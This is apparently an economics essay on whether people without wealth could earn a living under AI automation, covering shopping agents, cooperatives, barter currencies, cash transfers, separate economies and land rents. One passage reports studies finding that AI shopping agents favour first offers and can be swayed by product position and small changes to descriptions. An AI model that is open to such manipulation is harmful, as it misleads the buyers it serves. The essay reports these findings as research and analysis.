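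An older cooperative in New York shows how network effects and a lack of capital can together hold back a small service. In 2021 it took 15% of each fare and said its drivers earned about 30% more than on Uber or Lyft, according to Axios' *Attempting to reform gig work via co-ops* (2021). Tortorici interviewed its founders, staff and drivers during a crisis in 2024 for *The Blown Head Gasket Effect* (2026). The pressure to build a competitive app with little money had divided its developers from the drivers, and the cooperative lost access to its own app. AI programming might have made the app cheaper to build, but it would not have brought in more riders.

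### AI shopping agents

An AI shopping agent could weaken platforms by searching everywhere for the buyer. In the ride example, the small service loses riders who never open its app. An agent could check both services every time and pick the better one, so riders would use both without effort. It might also read all 3,000 product listings instead of the first 20, and find a knitter's own website, where there is no Etsy fee. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents will sharply reduce the effort of searching, comparing and negotiating. It also warns that sellers may be swamped with requests that take no effort to send.

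The counterclaim is that the companies that own the agents will become the new gatekeepers. When OpenAI introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it charged sellers a fee for each sale. It said that it did not favor these products in search results, but that when several merchants sold the same product, it ranked them partly by whether people could buy it inside ChatGPT. A seller who did not want to pay the fee could therefore rank lower. An agent that recommends one product also gives its owner more influence over buyers than a page of 20 results does.

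Platforms can also resist AI agents. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity to stop its agent from shopping on Amazon through customers' accounts. If platforms can keep agents out, agents won't be able to search everywhere, and small AI companies will find it harder than large ones to negotiate access.

Tests also give reason to doubt that AI agents choose well. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers let AI agents buy from one another in a simulated market. The agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, and responding fast gave a seller 10 to 30 times the advantage of offering better quality. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues had AI models shop on a mock website. The models' choices depended on where a product appeared on the page, and small changes to its description could raise its sales substantially.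 Both tests used models from 2025, and newer ones may be less biased. A seller without wealth could also use a cheap AI to respond instantly and improve a description, but all its rivals could do the same.

Agents will probably weaken marketplaces whose main advantage is that buyers look there first, as long as the law or competition keeps those marketplaces open to agents. They will probably weaken Uber much less, because riders need a car nearby and an agent can't provide one by searching. The companies that own the agents may find it harder than Uber did to become gatekeepers, since an AI assistant is useful to one person even if nobody else has it, and several companies offer good ones. That could change if an assistant stores years of a person's preferences and payment details that they can't transfer to another one.

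An honest shopping agent would make sellers without wealth easy to find, but new sellers would still be at a disadvantage because the agent, like human shoppers, would presumably read reviews, and they would have few. It would also compare prices more thoroughly than any human shopper, leaving sellers even less room to charge more than rivals.

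## Demand: who would buy from people with little income

Even a seller at the top of every search page needs buyers with money to spend. People who doubt that the poor could compete their way out of deprivation often say that the poor would have no customers. That objection combines three claims, each of which would be true under different conditions.

| Claim | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Poor people can't sell to their neighbours | Neighbours want the work and could offer something in return, but have no way to pay, or need what money they have for goods from outside |
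| The whole economy runs out of buyers when wages fall | The people who receive the income instead leave much of it unspent, and governments don't make up the difference |
| Richer people stop buying from poor people | Machines offer the same thing more cheaply, and few buyers care who did the work |

One claim can be true without the others. Sales of yachts and data centres could reach record levels while a repairer in a poor district has no customers. A cook in the same city could earn a good living from rich people who like to know who prepared their food.

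### How production creates income

Everything a buyer pays becomes somebody's income. When a repair sells for $30, some of the money goes to the repairer and the rest to whoever made the part, supplied the tools or owns the stall. People together therefore earn enough to buy what they produce. Economists call this Say's law, after Jean-Baptiste Say, who published a version of it in 1803. If AI lets one neighbour keep accounts and another fix phones, each can pay for the other's work with their own work.

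Trade breaks down if people hoard money. Joan and Richard Sweeney described a small example in *Monetary Theory and the Great Capitol Hill Baby-Sitting Co-op Crisis* (1977). About 150 couples in Washington looked after one another's children and paid in coupons, each worth half an hour. Most couples wanted to save some coupons, so they stayed home and waited to earn more. But they could earn coupons only when others went out, so hardly anyone went out or earned any. When the cooperative issued more coupons, couples started going out again.

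People may also lack a *means of payment*, which is anything sellers generally accept. Suppose a baker wants her shoes mended, the cobbler wants lessons for his son, and the tutor wants bread. No two of them can barter, and if none has money, nobody can buy first. They could solve this by recording who owes what in a notebook.

A notebook is no help with goods from outside, whose sellers want money they can spend elsewhere.

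### A village that buys fuel and medicine

Suppose a village has 100 households. Each earns $80 a month, spends $60 on its neighbours' food and services, and spends $20 on fuel and medicine from outside. The village therefore spends $2,000 a month outside and has to earn the same amount from outsiders, which it does by selling clothes in a nearby town.

The town's shops then switch to cheaper machine-made clothes, so the village's outside sales fall to $1,000 and its total income drops from $8,000 to $7,000. If households still spend three-quarters of their income locally, neighbours now sell one another $5,250 of goods and services instead of $6,000, which reduces income to $6,250 the next month. Income keeps falling until it reaches $4,000, when the quarter that leaves the village equals the $1,000 coming in. Trade between neighbours has halved, although everyone can do the same work as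 before.

The village could recover that local trade by issuing its own currency. Or local prices could halve, so that the remaining money went twice as far, though this would hurt people with fixed debts and rents. Either way, residents could again do $6,000 worth of work for one another, measured at the old prices. But they could still buy only $1,000 worth of fuel and medicine, and if the baker's oven used that fuel, there would be less bread too.

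AI would help the village most if it gave residents something new to sell to the town. It could also save them from paying for outside expertise, such as a lawyer's letter, but the villagers in this example spent their money on fuel and medicine.

### California's self-help cooperatives

In the spring of 1932, farmers around Los Angeles had vegetables and fruit that they couldn't sell, while people in the city were going hungry. Unemployed people with little money formed cooperatives that traded their labour for the surplus. The economists Taylor and Kerr (1934) reported in *Whither Self-Help?* that membership in Los Angeles County peaked at 75,000 families within a year. About half of these families were active and received up to 50% or 75% of a minimum food budget. Barbers, shoe repairers and professional people also worked for other members.

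YES! Magazine's *5,000 Years of Empire* says the movement provided a livelihood for more than 300,000 people in California. That is probably an overstatement. Seventy-five thousand families of four would make 300,000 people, but half the families in Los Angeles were inactive and the others still needed food from elsewhere.

The cooperatives had plenty of carrots and oranges but ran short of meat, staple foods, clothes and the petrol they needed to fetch the vegetables. Their work also earned them little. One manager told Taylor and Kerr that working in exchange for a farmer's rejected vegetables had earned the equivalent of about five cents an hour.

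Donations gradually replaced trade. Businesses gave petrol, tyres and clothing but preferred not to take work in return, because they thought any jobs should go to their own former employees. The county gave petrol and the city gave groceries, partly because politicians wanted members' votes. As farmers began to ask for more in return for vegetables, many cooperatives put more effort into seeking donations. Federal and county grants worth $120,000 then paid for food and petrol, but nearly every cooperative that accepted them lost the chance of a separate federal grant for productive equipment.

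A cooperative in Oakland kept closer to the original idea. It refused donations, credited every member with 100 points for an hour's work, and bought a small sawmill with a federal grant that it hoped to repay. Many members used their points to get better dental care than they had ever had. Food was harder to get, largely because Oakland was far from the farms.

Taylor and Kerr thought cooperatives with proper machinery might have supported themselves, but the movement never fully tested this. The writer Upton Sinclair's End Poverty in California campaign took over its leadership and promised it state support, according to *The Self-Help Cooperative Movement in Los Angeles, 1931-1940*. Sinclair wanted to turn idle farms and factories into worker cooperatives, but he lost the 1934 election for governor. From 1935 the federal Works Progress Administration offered unemployed people paid jobs,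 and many cooperative members left to take them.

### Argentina's barter clubs

Argentina's clubs were much larger and had their own money. They began in May 1995, when about 30 people in a suburb of Buenos Aires started exchanging home-made jam, toiletries and vegetables. They recorded trades in a notebook until there were too many, and in 1996 they began printing notes called *créditos*. As unemployment rose, clubs spread across the country. Gómez and de Wit cite an estimate of 2.5 million members in more than 5,000 clubs by early 2002 (*Contestations and Contradictions in the Argentine Redes de Trueque*). One of the founders gave the journalist Valente higher figures of nearly 3 million members and 8,000 clubs (*The Rise and Fall of the Great Bartering Network*, 2002).

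Members traded bread, second-hand clothes, haircuts, child care, dental treatment and legal advice. *The institutionalisation of currency circuits in Argentina (1998-2005)* (2018) reports that households could use créditos to buy food, clothes, home repairs and some health care. They still needed pesos or another official currency for electricity, water, transport, petrol and machines. A few local governments accepted créditos for taxes, which gave people another reason to take them as payment.

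The clubs made many people better off. *Secondary currency* (Colacelli and Blackburn, 2009) used surveys from 2002 and 2003 to estimate that members gained the equivalent of more than 15% of the average Argentine's monthly income. Excluding trade in used goods, these gains added 0.6% to the country's output. Membership was not random, so part of the gain might reflect more enterprising people joining. The study also found that people accepted créditos more readily where pesos were scarce, as one would expect if the clubs were making up for a missing means of payment.

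People who had been poor for a long time gained least. The first members were largely middle-class people who had lost their jobs but still had tools, skills, spare belongings and a few pesos. Poorer people joined later and mostly offered cleaning and gardening, which hardly anyone wanted to buy. Gómez, in *Governance and sustainability of the Argentine Complementary Currency Systems*, reports that electricians and plumbers were in demand, but neither they nor their customers had pesos for wire and spare parts. In clubs where most members were poor, there was too little food. A woman who sold cakes told Valente that she had earned plenty of créditos but could no longer find ingredients to spend them on.

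The currency then collapsed. Organisers had issued too many notes, including some to pay their own wages, and criminals forged many more. By October 2002 the leaders of the largest network believed 90% of its notes were fake. According to Gómez, a litre of cooking oil in one club cost one crédito in December 2001 and 3,500 a year later. The network recalled its notes and replaced only part of what each member held, so people who had saved créditos lost heavily.

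Members also got better alternatives to the clubs. In May 2002 the government began paying 150 pesos a month to unemployed heads of household with children at school, and the economy started to recover the next year. Half the clubs had closed by the end of 2002. About 300 remained in December 2006, or 6% of the peak number.

Forgery would be easier to prevent today, because members could pay by phone from accounts that a program checks. AI could also help a club find chains of trades like the one between the baker, the cobbler and the tutor. But AI could not have supplied the missing flour and wire. Members in both countries left when they could get cash, which suggests they had joined mainly because they had none.

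### What cash did in Kenya

*General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) examines what happened when poor people's neighbours got money. It reports an experiment across 653 villages in western Kenya, in which the charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 households between 2014 and 2017. One of the researchers had co-founded the charity. The money went to every household with a thatched roof in the chosen villages, whether or not it had a business, unlike grants for starting or expanding a firm.

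The researchers wanted to measure how the money spread to people who did not receive any, so they divided the area into groups of villages and randomly chose the groups in which two-thirds of the villages would receive transfers. In the other groups, one-third did. At the peak of the programme, a year's transfers equalled about 16% of everything the recipient villages produced.

Eighteen months after the transfers began, recipients were spending about 13% more than they would have otherwise. So were households that had received nothing, mostly because they earned more in wages. Business revenue rose by 65% in villages that received money and by 48% in the others. Businesses paid more in wages, but any rise in profits was too small to measure reliably. Among households that received nothing, most of the gains went to those too well off to qualify, so the poorest benefited less.

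Prices rose by only 0.1% on average, and by less than 1% even when the most money was arriving. Egger and colleagues suggest that this was because businesses had spare capacity. The average firm outside farming had 1.9 customers an hour, and many had no staff besides the owner. A mill owner who spends half the day waiting for grain can serve twice as many customers without a second mill. Businesses also hardly invested more, and no more of them opened, which suggests that they had lacked customers more than capital.

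Each dollar of transfers raised local income by about $2.50 in total. The reasoning is the same as in the village example. People spent about 93% of the money within 27 months, roughly four-fifths of it on local work and goods, so about 76 cents of each dollar became local income. If the people who earned those 76 cents spent them the same way, and so on, the total would be 0.76/(1 − 0.76), or about $3.20. The measured $2.50 is lower but of the same order. It is also uncertain because the researchers had little data on the first months, when people probably spent the most.

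These results are strong evidence that poor sellers can lack customers simply because their neighbours lack money. Other transfers may have smaller effects. Foreign donors funded these ones, so nobody in the area paid tax for them. Prices can also rise more where supplies are short. Egger and colleagues cite a study finding that a programme in the Philippines raised the price of protein-rich foods by 5% to 7%.

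Automation could also weaken the effect by drawing people's spending away from local producers. If people bought so many cheap machine-made goods from elsewhere that only 20 cents of each dollar stayed in the area, the formula would give 25 cents of extra local income instead of $3.20. The families who received the money would still be better off, and could buy more with it, but the mill owner would gain little.

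### Whether owners need mass customers

Some optimists argue that automation must stop before it impoverishes most people, because companies would otherwise have nobody to sell to. Martin Ford's *Rise of the Robots* (2015) explains the underlying worry that companies destroy the market for their own products when they replace workers with machines, because workers are also consumers and machines don't buy anything.

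A single company has little reason to avoid automating, however. Suppose a supermarket chain saves $1 million in wages by installing machines. If its former workers had spent a tenth of their pay in its shops, and a quarter of that was profit, the chain loses $25,000. Other companies lose the rest of those workers' spending. Every chain might be better off if none automated, but each still gains by automating.

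The economy as a whole would not necessarily run out of buyers either, because the income workers lose goes to someone else. Suppose an economy produces $100 worth of goods and pays $60 to workers, who spend it all, and $40 to owners, who leave a tenth of it idle. Total spending falls $4 short of output. If wages fall to $20 and owners receive $80, the shortfall doubles to $8. Companies could then cut production, which would lower incomes further. But the shortfall would close if owners spent all their income, if a government borrowed the idle $8 and spent it, or if a central bank cut interest rates enough for businesses to borrow it and invest.

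Owners' spending includes their investment in new factories and robots. Consumers buy about two-thirds of what the American economy produces, and most of the rest goes to businesses and governments. Moody's Analytics estimated in 2025 that the top tenth of earners accounted for almost half of consumer spending, though other economists think the share is lower. As wages fell, companies would make fewer cheap shoes and more of what owners, other companies and governments wanted, such as mansions, data centres and weapons.

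A shortage of buyers is therefore a real risk during a rapid change, especially if governments respond slowly, but it would not reliably stop automation. Some countries that export oil already have rich elites and a poor majority, because the oil sells abroad. The Argument warns that AI could make this worse, since a government could mine and sell its minerals without local workers.

Companies that sell to ordinary households would still have a reason to support cash transfers, because they would lose the most if their customers had no income. Poor people would therefore have some powerful allies, but their income would depend on a political decision, and they need that income more than owners need them as customers.

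### Paying more for work by people

Poor people could still earn money from owners who preferred human work. The blogger Gijs, in *A serious consideration of what a post AGI economy and labor market*, lists tailors, chefs, baristas, coaches and bodyguards among the workers whose customers pay partly for a human being. He reports an economist's experiment in which people would pay less for mass-produced goods, and less still if AI had made them. He also notes that Starbucks has been reversing some of its automation and its results have improved, though it also changed its stores in other ways.

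Other experiments suggest the preference for human work depends on the product. In *Preference for Human (vs. Robotic) Labor is Stronger in Symbolic Consumption Contexts*, Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2021) found that people care more about human work when a product expresses their taste or status than when they buy it for its function. People may also be more willing to say they would pay extra than to actually pay it. According to The Argument, workout videos have not replaced yoga classes, but demand for human work will probably survive mainly in such services, not in goods like socks.

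Bread is somewhere in between. Gijs pays about 15 Singapore dollars for a sourdough loaf. Rough figures he got from a chatbot put labour at 35% to 45% of an artisanal bakery's revenue. If robots worked for free and nothing else became cheaper, the loaf would still cost $8 to $10, so a human baker could compete if customers would pay another $5 to $7. Many might, since robots may not be able to make much better bread than a human can.

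If thousands of people who had lost other jobs opened bakeries, free entry would bring a baker's earnings down to those in other trades that sell human-made goods, a difficulty Gijs himself raises. Customers who had been paying partly for exclusivity might also lose interest as handmade bread became common.

As a rough calculation, suppose 80% of people own nothing, and their only income comes from owners who want human work. If owners spend 5% of the economy's total income on that work, not counting materials and rent, each of the 80% gets about 6% of the average income. How much that buys depends on how productive automation has made the economy. The table gives their income as a share of today's average, assuming that all prices fall by the same proportion.

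| Share of all income spent on human work | Output per person doubles | Output per person grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 25% |
| 5% | 12.5% | 62.5% |
| 20% | 50% | 250% |

In a much richer economy, even a weak preference for human work could keep many people out of deprivation while inequality soared. If output only doubled, owners would have to spend a large share of their income on human work to keep as many people out of deprivation. Gijs mentions an objection to the optimistic case, that people have not spent much more on live performers as they have got richer. But performers are only a small part of human services, and spending on care and education has grown a great deal. The assumption about prices may also be too favourable, because land and energy could become more expensive for poor people as everything else got cheaper.

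Trade among the poor would add to these incomes, and some economists believe it keeps them from falling below a minimum level. But as in the village, a few sales to richer people could pay for fuel and medicine, and so support much more local trade.

Those sales would be easiest for people who live near the owners. A poor person in San Francisco could cook for a rich family, but a villager in Kenya could sell only remote services, such as conversation or lessons by video, and would compete with people all over the world. Moving to a rich country might also become harder. The Argument predicts that voters there will become less willing to admit immigrants once their economies no longer need the labour.

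## The argument that the poor could always trade with one another

Even if the owners of machines stopped buying from people without wealth, those people could still work for one another. A *separate economy* is a group of people who produce for and trade with one another without using the machines that others own. Some economists argue that because people can always form one, full automation can't leave them poorer as a group than they were before. The argument has four premises:

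1. People shut out of the automated economy keep their labour and skills.
2. They can still get the land, tools and materials they use now.
3. A small economy is as productive per person as a large one.
4. Nobody stops them trading with one another.

If all four are true, the group can keep producing what it produced before. Its members would work for the automated economy only if that paid them more, so their total income can't fall.

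Tim Worstall argues in the Adam Smith Institute's *But what if AI and the robots do take all our jobs?* that ordinary people will either get to consume what the machines make and be rich, or not get to and still have jobs meeting one another's needs. The opinion piece in Computer Weekly also concludes that "we cannot be worse off than today". Worstall adds that machines took nearly all the jobs in farming, yet people who own neither land nor tractors now have more and cheaper food. But the farm workers' descendants found jobs that machines could not do, and full automation would leave no such jobs.

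Worstall imagines a world where nearly everyone is shut out. That group would include doctors, builders and farmers, and most of the customers poor people have now. If only the poor were shut out, they would lose their richer customers, like the village that could no longer sell clothes to the town.

### Restrepo's proof

The economist Pascual Restrepo gives the most precise version of the argument in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He models an economy with *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which he defines as the knowledge of how to do all economically valuable work with computers. The only inputs are human labour and computing power. One unit of a task takes either one unit of labour or *α* units of computing power, so *L* units of labour and *Q* units of computing power together complete *L* + *Q*/*α* units of the task. The model assumes constant returns to scale, competitive markets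 and computing power that grows without limit.

A worker's wage then depends on how much computing power the work saves. If it takes $40 worth of computing power to replace an hour of a nurse's work, the nurse can earn $40 an hour. In the simplest case, where the economy can't keep growing without more of every kind of work, total output is *A*(*Q* + *H*), where *Q* is all the computing power in the economy, *H* is the amount it would take to replace all human work, and *A* is the value of one unit of computing power. Workers together earn *AH*, so their share of all income is *H*/(*Q* + *H*).

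That share falls towards zero as computers multiply. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that the economy's computers might eventually perform 10⁵⁴. Eight billion people would then earn less than a trillionth of a trillionth of all income. But *AH* would not fall, because in the long run neither *A* nor *H* depends on the number of computers.

Restrepo then proves that total wages are never lower than before AGI. Suppose 1,000 workers with various skills produced an average of $50 worth of goods per person per day before AGI, and earn an average of only $40 a day after it.

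1. Move ten of them, with the same mix of skills as the whole workforce, to a "no-AGI zone" where they work in the old way.
2. Because returns to scale are constant, they produce $50 each, or $500 a day.
3. The rest of the economy loses what they used to add to it. In a competitive market that equals their wages, or $400 a day.
4. Total output has therefore risen by $100 a day. But competitive markets already arrange work so that output is as high as possible, so no such move can raise it. The average wage must have been at least $50.

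Nobody has to live in the zone for this to work. If wages were $40, somebody could profit by setting up a zone, and competition for workers would push wages up to $50.

Restrepo says the logic fails if production also needs other scarce inputs, because the zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for them. He expects the harm to be limited, partly because AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it did not, he adds, total income from wages, land and other scarce inputs would still rise, and "we own these other factors just as we own labor". That may be true of humanity as a whole, but people without wealth own hardly any land. The total could rise while income moved from their wages to other people's rents.

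The proof also compares the future with an economy that has no computing power. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a comment written for the same conference volume as Restrepo's paper, say it is unclear whether workers would gain as today's partial automation becomes full automation. If workers would average $60 a day without computers and earn $150 today, the proof rules out a fall to $50 but not a fall to $100. Restrepo's own results allow total wages to drop suddenly at some points on the way to full automation when better algorithms, rather than more computers, drive it. Thompson and colleagues also doubt that workers would receive the value of what they add if the owners of AI gained overwhelming political power.

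In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast episode about the paper, Fradkin called the idea that people could simply break away "ridiculous". Benzell objected that the model leaves out tools for people, which investors might stop paying for if robots brought higher returns. Both criticized the proof but still expected its conclusion. They thought average real wages would probably be higher a century after AGI than today, with Benzell putting the chance at about 70% and Fradkin at about 80%.

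### Why competition may pass the gains to workers

An older argument includes machines, buildings and materials, and does not need anyone to break away. Caselli and Manning (2017), in *Robot Arithmetic*, compare economies that are alike except that some have better technology. They reach three results:

- **The average worker gains** if investment goods, such as machines and buildings, do not become dearer relative to consumer goods.
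- **At least one type of worker gains** even if investment goods do become dearer.
- **Every type of worker gains** if people can move freely between occupations, because differences in pay then stay fixed and all wages rise or fall together.

The results assume constant returns to scale, perfect competition and a steady interest rate. The simplest case has one type of worker and one good. Workers receive whatever is left of output after paying for materials and capital:

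*wL* = *F* − *X* − (*r* + *δ*)*K*

Here *w* is the wage, *L* the number of workers, *F* output, *X* materials, *K* capital, *r* the interest rate and *δ* the share of capital that wears out each year.

Suppose a worker uses $100,000 of equipment to produce $50,000 worth of goods a year. Materials cost $10,000, wear costs $5,000 and interest at 5% costs another $5,000, which leaves $30,000 for the worker. A new technology then raises output to $54,000. The owner of the equipment can't keep the extra $4,000, because another investor would supply the same equipment for $10,000 a year. Employers compete for workers, so the wage rises to $34,000.

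If the interest rate also rises to 10%, however, the equipment costs $15,000 a year and the worker gets only $29,000. The new technology has made the worker poorer. Caselli and Manning describe what can happen when each of their assumptions fails:

| Assumption | What can happen if it fails |
|---|---|
| Constant returns to scale | The gains go to whoever owns an input that nobody can produce more of, such as a rare metal |
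| Perfect competition | Wages can fall if technology lets firms raise their markups, though a constant markup does no harm |
| Steady interest rate | Owners of capital take some or all of the gains, and wages may fall |
| Investment goods do not become relatively dearer | The average wage can fall, although some workers, such as those who make machines, still gain |

They consider the last assumption realistic, because most data show that investment goods have been getting cheaper relative to consumer goods. They see no clear reason why new technology would raise the interest rate. But they compare economies that have stopped growing, and note that in standard models the interest rate depends on growth. If full automation made the economy grow several times faster, interest rates could well rise. In one of Trammell's examples, wages fall towards zero even with constant returns to scale, because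 capital earns more in production that employs nobody.

Caselli and Manning say their method is not suited to robots that can do everything people can. Labour would no longer be scarce, and in their model wages and prices would both fall to zero, which they call an economy of "total abundance". Their results are therefore more useful for understanding AI as a tool than full automation. They first called a fall in all wages impossible, but in the version published two years later they call it "unlikely" (Caselli and Manning, 2019).

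Some evidence suggests that automation has raised average wages so far. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) estimates that the fall in labour's share of output accounted for 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019. A smaller share of a larger total can be worth more. Workers get $70 from a 50% share of $140, compared with $60 from a 60% share of $100, but a 10% share of $500 would give them only $50. In all 12 industrialised countries they studied, Autor and Kausik find that labour's share is still above the level that would maximise wages, so they expect further automation to raise wages. Under full automation, the share could fall far below that level.

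### Medicines, chips and the size of the group

*AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025) explains the usual reason for assuming constant returns to scale. If a second, identical Earth appeared, with a copy of every worker, tool and piece of land, the two together would produce twice as much as one. But people who form a separate economy have only their share of what already exists, and half a chip factory would make less than half as many chips.

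Trammell thinks constant returns are a reasonable approximation near the current size of the economy. Opening the border between two similar countries raises output in each by only a little, so being part of a larger market can't matter much. That is a good reason to think 100 million people could be about as productive per person as a billion, but it is little evidence of how productive a village would be.

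Suppose a plant that makes ten common medicines costs $20 million a year to run, however few pills it produces. Split among 100 million people, that is 20 cents each, but among 10,000 people it is $2,000 each, more than someone living on $3 a day spends in a year. A modern chip factory costs about $20 billion and depends on machines and chemicals from hundreds of specialised suppliers.

Even large countries do not make everything they need. India has 1.4 billion people and a huge drug industry, but it stopped making penicillin G, the starting material for many antibiotics, because Chinese plants made it more cheaply. It resumed production in 2024 with government subsidies.

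A small separate economy could grow food, build and repair houses, teach children, look after the sick and keep old phones working for years. But it would have to buy medicines and chips from outside, so it would need something to sell. A separate economy of hundreds of millions of people would include enough chemists and engineers to make its own medicines and chips. It would still need factories, and other people own the existing ones.

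### Whether members would stay

Cheap goods from outside will not necessarily break up a separate economy, because its members need outside money to buy them. Suppose a local cobbler takes six hours to make a pair of shoes, so other members must trade about six hours of their own work for a pair. Machine-made shoes cost $6. A member who can earn $2 an hour from outsiders will buy the machine-made pair, since it takes only three hours to earn the money. A member who can earn only 50 cents an hour would need twelve hours, and will go to the cobbler.

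If outsiders want nothing from the group, hardly any members can earn the money to buy from outsiders instead of from one another. This supports Worstall's argument, since members would trade with one another because they had no better choice. Cooperatives and barter clubs in California and Argentina also lost members mainly when people could get cash.

People who can sell to outsiders would probably leave first. A dentist might find rich patients who prefer a person to a machine. She would be better off, but the others would have no dentist. The remaining members could manage much as before if they still had a good mix of skills, but if only a few had rare skills and those few left, everyone else would become less productive, even though they still had their land and tools.

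The law also limits how freely the poor can trade with one another. An unlicensed dentist breaks the law by treating patients, even if they pay her in vegetables. The American tax authorities count barter as taxable income, and a community has to pay property tax in dollars, which it would not have if it sold nothing to outsiders.

### What the Amish show

Another essay, *Wages under superintelligence*, argues that AI would outbid people for machines and leave them with only what they could earn with their bare hands. A reader objected that the Amish, Mennonites and Inuit already do better than that, and asked why people who left the AI economy could not do the same.

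The Amish are Christian communities, mostly in the United States, that restrict their use of technology. They travel by horse and buggy, and most do not take electricity from the public grid. They number about 400,000, roughly twice as many as 20 years ago. They farm, build, sew and teach largely for themselves, and they help one another pay hospital bills and recover from fires. They are good evidence that a community can refuse much of modern technology without becoming miserable.

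But the Amish own land. In Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, home to one of the largest Amish communities, farmland often sells for more than $20,000 an acre. At that price, a 60-acre farm would cost over $1.2 million, which people without wealth couldn't pay. Many young Amish families can't afford it either, so they work in carpentry, construction or shops, or move to places where land is cheaper.

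The Amish also trade a great deal with outsiders. They sell furniture, sheds, quilts and food, buy cloth, steel, fuel and medicines, and go to ordinary hospitals for surgery. *The Amish* (2013), by Donald Kraybill, Karen Johnson-Weiner and Steven Nolt, reports that small businesses have replaced farming as the main source of income in many communities. Some of that income might survive full automation, since customers may like to know that a person made their table. But if outsiders bought only machine-made goods, the Amish would have trouble buying medicine and paying property tax.

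About 85% of Amish children join the church as adults, even though they could buy cheaper goods and earn more elsewhere. Faith and family keep them there, and baptised members who leave may be shunned. Amish children also finish school at about 14, which makes many outside jobs harder to get. A group of unemployed drivers and clerks would have none of these ties, and most people would not want to live under such rules.

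The law has also granted the Amish exemptions. Congress exempted self-employed Amish people from Social Security in 1965 because their communities look after their own members, and in 1972 the Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after eighth grade. A new separate economy would need similar tolerance from a government whose income might come mostly from the owners of machines.

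### A group's total and one person's income

Restrepo's proof supports only the conclusion that workers' total income does not fall. Individual workers could still lose income, and deprivation could continue, because a group's total income can rise while some of its members become much poorer.

| Worker | Daily income before | Daily income after |
|---|---|---|
| Dentist | $80 | $150 |
| Translator | $50 | $15 |
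| Driver | $40 | $15 |
| Cook | $20 | $25 |
| Cleaner | $10 | $10 |
| Total | $200 | $215 |

The translator and the driver could get their old incomes back by forming a separate economy only if the dentist and the cook joined them, because those incomes depended on all five working together. But the dentist has no reason to give up $70 a day to join. In the proof, the group that leaves has the same mix of skills as the whole workforce, which avoids this problem but means the result holds only for average income.

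Even Restrepo's model implies that individuals lose. When better algorithms drive automation, the wage for a skill drops suddenly once computers can do the last task that required it, because people with that skill have no other work that pays as well. Trammell also points out that when people have different skills and can't retrain, full automation may lower almost everyone's wages even if returns to scale are constant. All the gains could go to a few people whose skills machines make more valuable.

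Average pay can also mislead if it leaves out people without jobs. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) distinguishes changes in the number of jobs people do from changes in what each job pays. If 100 people earn $50 a day and automation leaves only ten of them employed, at $200 a day, average pay per job quadruples, but total labour income falls from $5,000 to $2,000 a day. Caselli and Manning avoid this mistake by counting unemployed people as workers who earn nothing.

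Caselli and Manning also suggest that a government could make everyone better off by taxing the workers who gain and paying those who lose, without taxing robots. In the example, a tax of $60 on the dentist's higher income would fully compensate the translator and the driver and still leave the dentist $10 better off. They admit that this may be politically difficult, especially if winners and losers live in different countries. Young people can also choose trades that pay better, which spreads the gains over time, though a 50-year-old driver is unlikely to become a dentist.

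### A floor at today's level

Even a guarantee that nobody would become worse off would not end poverty. The World Bank estimates that about 800 million people live on less than $3 a day. Many of them trade mainly with neighbours who are as poor as they are, and a separate economy would let them continue to do so. At best, the argument implies that a farmer's family that now goes hungry before each harvest need not go hungry more often.

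The floor could also be below what poor people in rich countries have today, because much of their income doesn't come from trading with one another. Many of the poorest American households live partly on savings or government benefits. A cleaner in San Francisco may earn $25 an hour from a software engineer, but a neighbour with no job couldn't pay that. If the engineer bought a robot and benefits stopped, trade among the poor would replace only a small part of the cleaner's lost income.

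Cheap knowledge might slightly raise the minimum living standard of poor people who trade only with one another, since they can use ideas from outside without owning the machines that produced them. An open-weight model on one old laptop could help a village diagnose crop disease, design a better stove or teach children to read, but it could not supply land, metal or electricity.

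## Competition for land, energy and machines under full automation

Poor people could lose their livelihoods under full automation even if nobody stopped them from working or trading with one another. They need land for homes and crops, energy for heating and transport, and equipment for their work. If the owners of automated businesses will pay more for these inputs, people without wealth will get less of them. Restrepo allows for this exception in the proof that total wages can't fall.

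### A tenant farmer and a landowner

Suppose a farmer's output is the square root of the acres farmed, so one acre yields 1 unit of food and four acres yield 2. A tenant rents more land as long as the extra food is worth more than the extra rent. At a rent of *r* units of food per acre, the tenant does best by renting 1/(4*r*²) acres and keeps 1/(4*r*) units after paying the landlord. Now suppose automated producers push the rent from 0.5 to 2 because they want the land for solar panels, data centres or farms run by robots.

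| | Rent of 0.5 | Rent of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Acres the tenant farms | 1 | 1/16 |
| Food the tenant grows | 1 | 0.25 |
| Rent the tenant pays | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Tenant's income | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Income of a farmer who owns one acre | 1 | 2.125 |

The tenant loses three-quarters of their income even though they are no worse at farming. The owner earns as little from farming as the tenant but also gets 2 from the land. A farmer who owns a quarter of an acre has an income of 0.625 both before and after, and anyone who owns less loses income.

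AI could also help the tenant. If its advice doubled the harvest from any given plot, the tenant would keep 1/*r* instead of 1/(4*r*). At the higher rent, that is 0.5, as much as the tenant kept before the rent rose. If the rent then rose to 8, the tenant would again keep 0.125.

American tenant farmers already face a mild version of this competition for land. Cropland rents for about $160 an acre a year on average, while solar developers often pay $1,000 or more. The landowner gains from a solar lease, but the tenant who farmed the field has to find other land to farm. So far solar farms cover so little land that they have hardly affected rents elsewhere.

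### Barnett's case for wages below subsistence

Barnett argues that AI that can do every job could push wages below what people need to survive. Developers can copy such an AI as fast as they can get hardware to run it, so the supply of labour could grow enormously while other inputs grow more slowly.

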